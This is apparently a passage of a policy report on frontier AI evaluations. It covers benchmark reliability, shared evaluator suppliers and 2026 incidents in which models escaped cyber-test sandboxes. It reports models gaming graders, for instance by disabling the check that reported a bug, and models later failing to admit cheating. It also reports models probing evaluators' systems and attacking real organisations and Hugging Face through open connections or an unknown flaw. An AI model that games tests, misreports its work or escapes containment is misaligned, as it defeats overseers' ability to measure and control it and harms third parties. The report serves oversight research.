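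This was the most frequent form of successful cheating that CAISI found. But the 4.8% reported earlier doesn't apply to other testers, because CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones. The benchmark's developers have since closed loopholes in the public version, and ddkang writes in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the main fixes lowered agents' success rates.

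The scoring on SWE-bench Verified was harder to cheat. o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would not have worked as real repairs, for instance by disabling the check that had reported the bug. Hamin and Edelman report this kind of cheating in at least 0.2% of the logs, and looking up newer code in another 0.1%.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined for guessing tried to guess a Cybench solution at least once, some in most of their attempts, and none guessed right. The grader was strict enough that these guesses didn't affect scores, but they show that testers can't assume a loophole will go unused. CAISI's percentages are lower bounds because its search may have missed cases.

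Forbidding shortcuts can instead make scores too low. CAISI had told models working on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about the flaw, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. A model that obeyed the rule strictly would not have downloaded the code and might have scored lower than one that ignored the rule. CAISI has since rewritten it. If several institutes had copied the old wording, they could all have underestimated the more obedient models.

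AISI looked for cheating in its own cyber tests in 2026, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside a task's scope, whether or not it succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did not do so consistently more often. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate can't be compared with CAISI's 0.3% or 4.8% because CAISI counts only successful cheating.

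AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those results. It used an AI monitor to detect cheating attempts, and the monitor may have missed some. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

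In one case, AISI had accidentally configured a task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept looking for another way to get the answer and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from a service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage and no leak. A broken task normally lowers a score, but this one also gave the model a reason to look for a loophole. If several testers shared such a task, they might record a false failure for one model and a false success for another.

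### What a virology score means

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of 322 questions from SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit whose other tests appeared earlier. The questions ask for help with virology experiments that have gone wrong, and often include an image of the result. Their writers aimed to test practical knowledge that virologists learn at work and that an internet search won't find. In the recommended format, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones.

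Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that the best model in mid-2025, o3, scored 43.8%. Because the scoring is all or nothing, these percentages understate the knowledge of both the experts and the model. On a question with five statements, for example, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right only 22% of the time. A score of 44% would require 85% accuracy on each statement.

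Even a correct score can be misread. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the VCT saturated, meaning too easy to be informative, because models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score was still under 50%. The questions are also so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on, so some answers in the key may be disputable.

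Ho and Berg studied what eight AI companies had published about tests for biological risk. Three question sets came up most often: the VCT; parts of LAB-Bench, which tests skills useful to a biology research assistant; and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests hazardous textbook knowledge. Automatically graded question sets, including these three, made up much of the testing:

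| Developer and model | Biological evaluations reported | Of these, automatically graded question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 |

These counts are from June 2025 and don't measure how much weight each test had in a decision. But they show that developers who seemed to have assessed biological risk separately had asked their models some of the same questions. There were exceptions, such as a part of LAB-Bench that OpenAI had rewritten so that models had to answer in their own words. Four of the eight companies had published nothing about whether they had run such tests.

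Sharing the questions lets the developers compare their models, which private tests don't, but it also leads them to share assumptions. Someone who takes a high score as a sign of danger assumes that a model's knowledge would help a novice in the laboratory. Ho and Berg thought a low score was good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score was much harder to interpret because the questions don't test manual skill or access to equipment. Even a low score is good evidence only if the questions cover the kinds of help that matter.

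Hong and colleagues tested the link between knowledge and laboratory success in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could consult AI models and one that had only ordinary internet resources. The main outcome was whether participants completed a full sequence of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

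This result is compatible with the VCT's, because the benchmark measures a model's knowledge and the trial measures what people achieve with the model's help. A model may be able to explain why an experiment failed, while the novice doesn't know what to ask, misunderstands the advice or lacks the manual skill to follow it. But the trial does weaken the assumption that novices will succeed if the model they use outscores experts.

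The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on its main outcome. The percentages match four successes among 77 people and five among 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points fewer successes with AI to about 6 points more, so the result is compatible with AI having nearly doubled the success rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

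Newer models might also help more than the mid-2025 models in the trial, and people may have become better at using AI models. Before the trial's results appeared, Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory studies can err in both directions. Supplying equipment removes an obstacle that real attackers face, but participants have less time and motivation than a determined group.

A laboratory trial costs far more than a set of questions, so developers can't easily run one for every release. But it doesn't rely on the questions' main assumption. One trial, though inconclusive, put some limits on how large the benefit could have been at the time.

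### One set of tasks behind many doubling times

METR's time horizon shows how one dataset can look like several sources. METR takes its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them so that it can measure how long they need. It then runs a model on each task about six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

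P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β describes how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. It also does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Because results vary so much between tasks of similar length, METR's choice of tasks can change the horizon a lot.

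In January 2026, METR published a revised task set and recalculated how long the horizon of leading models takes to double. Many of the figures that readers may meet come from this work:

| Doubling time | Period | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | METR's original 170 |
| 165 days | Since 2023 | METR's original 170 |
| 109 days | Since 2024 | METR's original 170 |
| 197 days | Since 2019 | METR's revised 228, with old results for the earliest models |
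| 131 days | Since 2023 | METR's revised 228 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | METR's revised 228 |

One of the lead researchers wrote in METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. This figure, "seven months" and "131 days" all come from METR's tasks, and they differ mostly because of the period chosen. Someone who read the three figures in separate places might think that three groups had studied the question.

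The choice of doubling time matters for forecasts. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one, roughly a month of full-time work, takes 3.3 doublings, which would take about 21 months at 196 days per doubling and about 10 months at 89 days. Two forecasters could reach these different dates from the same data. A third who confirmed one of the dates with the same figures would add no new evidence about AI progress.

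AISI wrote in its trends report that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, based on its own evaluations. This is closer to a second source, because an error in METR's tasks would not automatically affect AISI's. But AISI measured different abilities, so its figure neither confirms nor contradicts METR's seven-month doubling time for software work.

METR's January revision also showed how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 of those it kept. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The lower starting points and higher recent values made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

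The new doubling time since 2023 was within the old one's margin of error, but this is weaker support than it seems because, as in METR's comparison of frameworks, the margin allows for an entirely different set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the revised set came from the original. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

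METR's data remain weakest on long tasks. The revised set has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. If the estimates are too high, the strongest models' time horizons will be too long in every publication that uses those horizons. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

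*How to game the METR plot*, published on LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks covered the range of one to four hours, where leading models' horizons fell in 2025. Because the task topics are public, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR's human completion times came from a small, biased sample of people. METR has acknowledged that its tasks are tidier than most real work.

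In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. At 131 days per doubling, 20% is about six weeks of progress. The doubling times in the table predate the correction and are probably a little too short, because the correction lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones.

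METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so others can check part of this work. A forecaster who copied the published horizons would have inherited the regularization mistake, but one who fitted curves to the raw data with separately written code could have avoided it. Both would have inherited any scoring errors or undetected cheating in the original runs. METR checks its runs for cheating, but as AISI notes, cheating still significantly affected its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Detecting errors in the tasks or the human times would require different tasks and other people to attempt them.

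## The same evaluators working for several governments and developers

Writing different tasks requires people who can recognise a dangerous ability in biology or hacking, and a handful of organisations supply many of these people. SecureBio, FAR.AI, METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have each worked with at least one government body and at least one frontier developer. If one of these evaluators makes a wrong assumption, it may repeat it in its work for every client, even when each client gets its own questions and software.

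### Who works for whom

Much of the evidence comes from the evaluators' own websites. On 2 February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced FAR.AI's role in a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio (2026) announced a contract with the EU AI Office the next day. METR also has a paid contract with the office and counts AISI among its funders. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it considerable free use of their models. Apollo Research reports that it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025. Holmes, in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* also lists Meta as a client.

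| Evaluator | Client or partner | Date | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | CAISI | 2025 | Paid contract, on SecureBio's account |
| SecureBio | EU AI Office | Announced February 2026, for three years | Paid contract |
| SecureBio | Several unnamed developers | 2025 | Licences for its tests |
| SecureBio | OpenAI | April and October–November 2026 | Pre-release tests; payment unconfirmed |
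| FAR.AI | EU AI Office | Announced February 2026, for three years | Paid contract |
| FAR.AI | One developer | By 2025 | Jailbreak tests; payment unconfirmed |
| METR | EU AI Office | Undated | Paid contract |
| METR | AISI | Undated | Funding for METR |
| METR | Anthropic | September 2026 | Pre-release test, without payment |
| METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Undated | Joint risk assessment, without payment |
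| Apollo | EU AI Office, US institute | Before 2025 | Advice |
| Apollo | "All major labs" | 2025 | Evaluations; payment unconfirmed |
| Irregular | AISI | January 2024 to June 2025 | Three paid contracts |
| Irregular | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | By 2025 | Paid work |
| Irregular | Meta | By 2026 | Tests; terms unconfirmed |

A paid contract can give an evaluator influence at the start of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of, hired Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, three times in 2024. DSIT (2024) awarded the first contract directly in January and later raised its value by half to £293,151. In September, DSIT awarded a second contract, worth £459,875, for research on attacks against safeguards and ways to stop them. The third, for which DSIT paid £459,000, covered cyber evaluations. Pattern Labs had to plan a comprehensive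 set of tests, justify its choices, write the questions and comment on DSIT's own tests. If Pattern Labs overlooked a type of attack, both AISI's tests and those Pattern Labs ran for developers could have missed it.

The two testers still reached different findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. AISI placed the model at the frontier of cyber capability, while Irregular found no improvement. AISI had built its own cyber range by then, and the old contracts evidently had not made the two testers interchangeable. They may still share some methods. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the UK government and Anthropic both used SOLVE, an Irregular framework, and that Anthropic used it to assess the cyber risks of Claude 4.

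Evaluators' advice to governments creates a looser link. Apollo Research joined several working groups at the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a member of the US institute's consortium, according to its *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem*. Its research also informed its comments on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts*. Such advice can shape the rules that other testers follow, but it doesn't by itself lead two governments to use the same test.

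### SecureBio's clients in Washington, Brussels and industry

SecureBio has the best documented overlap. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), by SecureBio's executive director and its director of AI, says that all the frontier labs have cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or risk frameworks. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and says SecureBio has licensed tests to several labs.

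SecureBio's announcement of the EU contract describes it as the second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an award from CAISI. Mueller and Donoughe call the CAISI award a "Bio R&D contract", which could mean new research rather than existing tests, so it is unclear whether CAISI asks models the same questions as SecureBio's other clients. Under the EU contract, SecureBio will work over three years to fit established tests, including its virology test, the VCT, into the Commission's assessments. Over the same period, it will write custom tests for gaps in coverage, compare models with human experts and build software for running the tests.

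The Commission and the developers would then share the VCT's questions and any errors in its answer key. They might also share threat models. FAR.AI, SecureBio and their partners will develop the Commission's threat models in workshops with the AI Office, and SecureBio's specialists may assume the same kind of attacker there as they do when they write tests for developers.

Expert baselines are also shared. SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested for a week in April 2026, shows how much a finding can depend on them. The model scored 52.0% on the VCT, and SecureBio ranked it above every expert who had taken the test, but experts often answered only some of the questions. On a separate test of very rare knowledge, the model beat all the experts except one, who had answered just two questions. If the experts in a shared baseline were unusually good, every client would think a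 model further from expert level than it was, while unusually weak experts would cause false alarms for them all.

Clients can still interpret the same results differently. In one of SecureBio's tasks, GPT-5.5 had to plan protein design work with possible harmful uses. It stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because the safer alternatives it offered met many of the original criteria. Regulators could therefore disagree about whether the safeguard worked, depending on whether they counted refusals or read the answers. Thresholds can also differ. OpenAI sets its own, while the consortium will draft some for the AI Office, so the same score could exceed the AI Office's threshold but not OpenAI's.

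SecureBio has also given several developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data. If its experts overlooked a topic, the developers would leave it in the data, and SecureBio's tests might not cover it either. The safeguard and the test would then fail together, which is worse than two tests failing together because the model would also be more dangerous.

SecureBio designed the BioTIER benchmark to inform developers' filtering and refusal policies, then used it to test GPT-5.5. The benchmark's 542 prompts are divided into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. If SecureBio's experts had wrongly classified a dangerous request as one to answer, a developer who followed their advice would get full marks for a model that helped with it. No such mistake is known, and using the same standard for advice and testing can also help a developer find where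 a safeguard doesn't work as intended.

### The EU's six lots

SecureBio's European contract is part of *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a six-lot European Commission tender for outside help with enforcing the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks or restrict its availability. Tests done under these contracts could therefore support a legal order, whereas AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

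The Commission first announced a budget of €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. When it published the tender on 10 July 2025, the estimate was €9.33 million (licitatia.ro, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, 2025). The budgets below come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong forum post based on the earlier total, so the final amounts may differ.

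| Lot | Subject | Early budget | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Unconfirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Lead unconfirmed; METR has a contract on this subject |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Lead unconfirmed; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
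| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Unconfirmed | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The first five lots cover much the same services. Contractors build risk models, scenarios and thresholds in workshops with the AI Office. They write new tests, bring existing public ones into the same framework, and produce a standard procedure and reporting template. They also carry out studies on request and brief the Commission on new developments. A contractor can therefore influence every step from the threat model to the interpretation of a score.

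Within the Commission's own programme, FAR.AI is part of two lots and will try to break through models' safeguards in both the CBRN and the manipulation work. If FAR.AI's methods fail against a new kind of safeguard that a determined attacker could get past, the Commission may underestimate both risks.

SaferAI helps lead the risk modelling for Lot 1 of the European work, and in October 2025 DSIT paid it £63,543 to review AISI's methods of risk assessment, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). A reviewer who knows two institutes' methods can point out what one has found and the other has missed. But if SaferAI's own idea of a good risk assessment has a gap, it may approve the same gap in AISI's methods and build it into the European ones.

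The Commission chose evaluators outside the usual ones for the sociotechnical work. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, leads a consortium that includes TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford, under a contract that runs to the end of 2028. Because they cover a different risk from the organisations testing biology and loss of control, they won't catch mistakes in the CBRN tests.

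Lot 6, the software lot, could affect all the others. SecureBio already runs its agent tests on Inspect. If the Lot 6 supplier also builds on Inspect, a fault in the framework could affect the Commission's results as well as those of AISI, CAISI and METR.

### Private tests from a shared supplier

The tender asks for new tools that are "private to the Commission". Private tests avoid some of the faults that public benchmarks pass on, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen and models can't have memorised the answers. A wrong answer in the VCT's key also doesn't affect a question that SecureBio writes from scratch.

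However, the people who write the private questions may also have written the public test. Even if they keep the finished questions secret, they may think of the same attackers, prefer the same question format and recruit experts from the same circle.

Suppose that two bodies each miss a danger 10% of the time. Of those 10 percentage points, 4 come from faults in particular questions, 3 from assumptions that the supplier brings to all its work, and 3 from mistakes that each body makes by itself. The chance that both miss the danger depends on what they share:

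| What the two bodies use | Shared part of the 10 points | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions from one supplier | 7 | 7.1% |
| Different private questions from one supplier | 3 | 3.5% |
| Unrelated questions and suppliers, with independent errors | 0 | 1.0% |

In this invented example, private questions halve the chance of a joint miss, but it is still three and a half times what it would be if the misses were independent. The benefit would be smaller if most errors came from the supplier's assumptions, and larger if most came from bad questions. Nobody has published the real proportions of these errors for any evaluator.

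The last row is also too favourable to separate suppliers. Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that two suppliers working independently may still miss the same hard cases. A shared supplier has one advantage over them, because it knows what it has already asked and can write the next test about something else. SecureBio's plan to fill gaps in the Commission's coverage could work this way, but it would not help with dangers that nobody at SecureBio has thought of.

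The Commission could get more from the same budget by asking someone outside the consortium to write a small part of each private test. If a model did well on SecureBio's questions and badly on the outsider's, or the reverse, the Commission would have a reason to investigate. Two tests from one supplier could also produce different results, but comparing them would not reveal a mistaken assumption that both share.

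### Common funders and common training

Some evaluators are also linked to developers through funding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes grants from the AI Safety Fund of the Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up. The fund supported the development of SecureBio's VCT and Nemesys Insights' benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. SecureBio and Nemesys now both work on the EU's Lot 1, so the regulator will get help from two evaluators whose earlier tests were partly funded by the industry it regulates.

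If the funders wanted reassuring results, evaluators who hoped for another grant might make their questions too hard or set their thresholds too high. The VCT's results show little sign of this bias, since models outscore expert virologists on the test, but one unwelcome result doesn't rule out pressure on other projects.

The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit, also funded a laboratory study whose design matches the trial of 153 novices described earlier. The two are probably the same study. If so, the same funder supported research using two very different methods.

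Other funding links cross the line between government and industry:

- AISI helps fund METR, and both test models for OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Google and DSIT both have contracts with Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*.
- OpenAI supports AISI's Alignment Project, a research programme, as it states in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

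None of these links is evidence that anyone softened a result. METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and acknowledged that it had conflicting incentives. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This makes METR more independent of the developers but doesn't change the tasks it uses.

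Honest evaluators with similar training can make the same error even when no one pressures them. Three specialists in virology, immunity, microbial genomics and related fields, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, questioned GPT-5.5 for SecureBio for about 22 hours in total. They were well placed to notice whether the model's biology was right, but perhaps less so to notice that it could help someone buy equipment under a false name. Three more virologists might miss this too, even with no financial ties to anyone, whereas an expert in smuggling might catch it even if the developer paid for the work.

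Staff moves between organisations could cause either problem. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it, while one who used to work there may keep using the company's usual methods for getting results out of its models. Barnes wrote that the pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit, which is a reason to expect evaluators to have a strong incentive to move to developers. But competition for staff is not evidence that any particular move changed an evaluation's findings.

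### What "independent" means in testers' reports

Sharing suppliers would mislead readers only if they took agreement between reports as independent confirmation. The published wording is only weak evidence that they do. The "informational" heading in the GPT-6.2 card, which apparently covers the outside biology tests, doesn't describe them as confirming OpenAI's own findings. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 compares the model with human experts and with other models SecureBio has tested, but doesn't claim that other assessors agree.

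METR describes its September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 as an "independent, predeployment evaluation". The word "independent" is fair if it refers to organisational independence, but a reader could easily think it also means that METR's errors are independent of other evaluators' errors. METR uses AISI's software and plugins, so the two could make some of the same errors.

Someone who read five developers' system cards and found a SecureBio test in each might count five sources of evidence about biological risk, even if all five had used the same questions. Mueller and Donoughe reasonably present the citations as a sign of how widely people use SecureBio's work. They also write that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk remains an open question, which agreement between the five cards would not answer.

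### Why clients choose the same evaluators

British procurement notices suggest that some expertise is scarce. On Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, officials justified one award without competition by saying that only Pattern Labs could supply the services. DSIT (2024) gave the same reason for buying £235,084 worth of biology tests from FutureHouse, a company in San Francisco. DSIT also received only one bid for a review of AISI's methods, and awarded the contract to SaferAI. However, officials must give such a reason to skip a competition, so their statements are not neutral assessments of the market.

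Open competitions attracted more interest. According to DSIT's *LLM Bio Benchmarking* (2024), Deloitte beat three other bidders to a £400,000 contract to write automated chemical and biological tests. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) recorded 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, for a £5 million contract that Rethink Priorities UK won. The pool of bidders was clearly larger than the five organisations that appear most often, though not all 18 were necessarily capable evaluators.

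Britain has bought biology tests from suppliers other than SecureBio through the Deloitte and FutureHouse contracts. SecureBio makes the VCT available to regulators, so AISI might use it as well. If AISI ran tests from all three suppliers, it could check whether SecureBio's questions gave a different picture of a model than the other two sets of tests.

An evaluator that works for many clients also learns things that a newcomer can't. SecureBio could tell OpenAI how GPT-5.5 compared with rival models on identical questions. It also knew that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had refused to answer more than 90% of the questions on one test about dangerous pathogens, which made its score on the rest a poor basis for comparison. An evaluator that had seen only OpenAI's models might have mistaken a higher score from Opus 4 for greater ability across the whole test.

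An evaluator's access to developers' systems depends on trust as much as skill. METR's *Why donate?* describes its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside AI companies might escape their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. These rivals would probably be slower to open their systems to four unfamiliar evaluators. Biological tests are also harder to spread across many evaluators, because the questions themselves can be dangerous and giving them to more organisations would make a leak more likely. Nemesys's benchmark had to go through a review of such hazards before publication.

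A serious break-in at a shared evaluator could expose every developer it works with. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly reachable systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

These are good reasons for each client to hire an experienced evaluator, but weaker reasons for all of them to hire the same one for the same question. DSIT could, for example, keep Irregular for difficult cyber work and give a newcomer a smaller contract to test one finding in a different way. The newcomer might be less accurate overall but still catch an error that Irregular's experience made harder to see.

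### New demand for evaluators in 2026

Demand for outside testing was growing before 2026. In an October 2025 notice, DSIT (2025) said AISI needed to "massively increase" its number of tests by getting them from outside. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular announced $80 million in funding. Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing demand when it left its fiscal sponsor (an organisation that handles a project's legal and financial matters) and became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose).

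Much of this growth may make existing evaluators bigger without adding new ones. Irregular and Apollo can hire more staff and test more models, but the new hires will probably learn the methods already in use there. Apollo is also setting up a team to build products for monitoring AI agents. If it sells these products to the developers it evaluates, it will have a second commercial tie to those companies.

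Contract awards can also mislead about which evaluators are new. The £5 million notice names Rethink Priorities UK, which is not one of the five main evaluators, but it identifies only the legal contractor. The organisation named on a contract does not always do the testing, as Apollo's years under a fiscal sponsor show.

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. It wrote that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a commercial interest in more outside testing, but its point about timing holds no matter who does the testing. In its week with GPT-5.5, for example, SecureBio could learn little about what the model had done during training.

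Embedding evaluators in developers could spread the work among more organisations, because a developer may not want someone with full access to its plans to hold the same position at a rival. It could also make the evaluators' errors more like the developer's, since an outsider who uses the company's logs, monitoring software and internal tests will miss whatever those sources miss. To form an independent view, the evaluator would need to bring some of its own tests and choose which records to examine.

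Anthropic has turned to Accenture for an embedded evaluator, according to a headline carried by ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. That adds a large consultancy to the pool of evaluators, but its specialists are to monitor how Anthropic develops its models, which may not involve a new measurement of what the models can do. ITPro also carried a report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, a government institute that builds its own cyber ranges. If the report is right, Anthropic gained an evaluator inside the company, but AISI did not test that model.

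## One vendor's misconfigured tests at several AI companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each separately disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cyber tests. All four companies had used test environments from the same vendor, Irregular, and in each case the models had an internet connection that they weren't supposed to have.

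### How the cases came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an unrelated incident in which models in one of its own tests had attacked Hugging Face. The disclosure led Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been offline. It began the review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet through an Irregular test and then entered real systems. They affected three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

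Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Some of the public announcements took much longer:

| Company | When it learned of its case | When the public did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own search | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Early August |
| Google | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September |

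Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) after the technology news site The Information reported it. Google's test took place in May, and the company confirmed the incidents to the Wall Street Journal. Google had not thought the incidents worth disclosing because they did no harm and the model stopped once it identified the systems as real, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

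Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and one of them showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entering outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found no other case as severe.

Some of Irregular's tests therefore had an open connection as early as January, but nobody noticed until July. One reason is that the fault rarely had visible effects. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, puts the rate of incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At 1 in 10,000, a customer who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 10% chance of seeing an incident, and would have had to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. It would have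 been much easier to look for the fault by checking from inside the sandbox whether a public website would open.

### Whether it was the same fault

Irregular says that in the scenario behind several of the cases, the model helps a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data from a database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name and, by their account, overlooked a little-known website with the same name. The model's instructions included the addresses of the simulated target. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a few it attacked the real website.

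| Company | Model | Unintended internet access | Invented name matched a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Yes | Not reported |
| Google | An older Gemini model | Yes | Yes |

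Every case involved an open connection. The name was a second mistake, which let some models confuse a real target with the invented one. The name would have done no harm in a closed environment, and Mythos 5 and the research model reached outside systems without that second mistake.

The evidence is thinnest for Meta, which blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular but published no full report. An Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

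Irregular went further in August, writing that all the disclosures after Anthropic's concerned one issue from a single scenario. That may be true of the other companies' cases, but the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July each involved a different scenario. Whatever left the connection open therefore affected more than the test with the unlucky name, and correcting the name alone would not have been enough.

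### Incidents with other causes

Two other incidents that summer are easy to confuse with Irregular's. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which arose in an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI had isolated the test environment from the internet except for a controlled way to install software. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open.

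AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. OpenAI reports that AISI began the evaluation on 25 July and later identified 19 actions it had not authorised, two of them by an OpenAI model. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular and its customers took about six months to notice their problem, compared with three days for AISI.

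Some reports merged these cases. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) treats the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's part of the Irregular affair. Readers of that article would blame Irregular for two different weaknesses, and might expect a fix there to prevent another escape from OpenAI's own environment, which it could not do.

### What to count

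The disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google provide little more than one observation about how often test environments fail, because the same supplier had left models connected each time. Counting them as four separate findings would make leaks look common across the industry, including at suppliers uninvolved in these tests.

Adding up the victims is also misleading, because the total probably counts the same website more than once. Anthropic's July disclosure involved three organisations, Google's three, and OpenAI's and Meta's one each, which makes eight, but Irregular reports that several customers' models were involved in the incident with the matching name.

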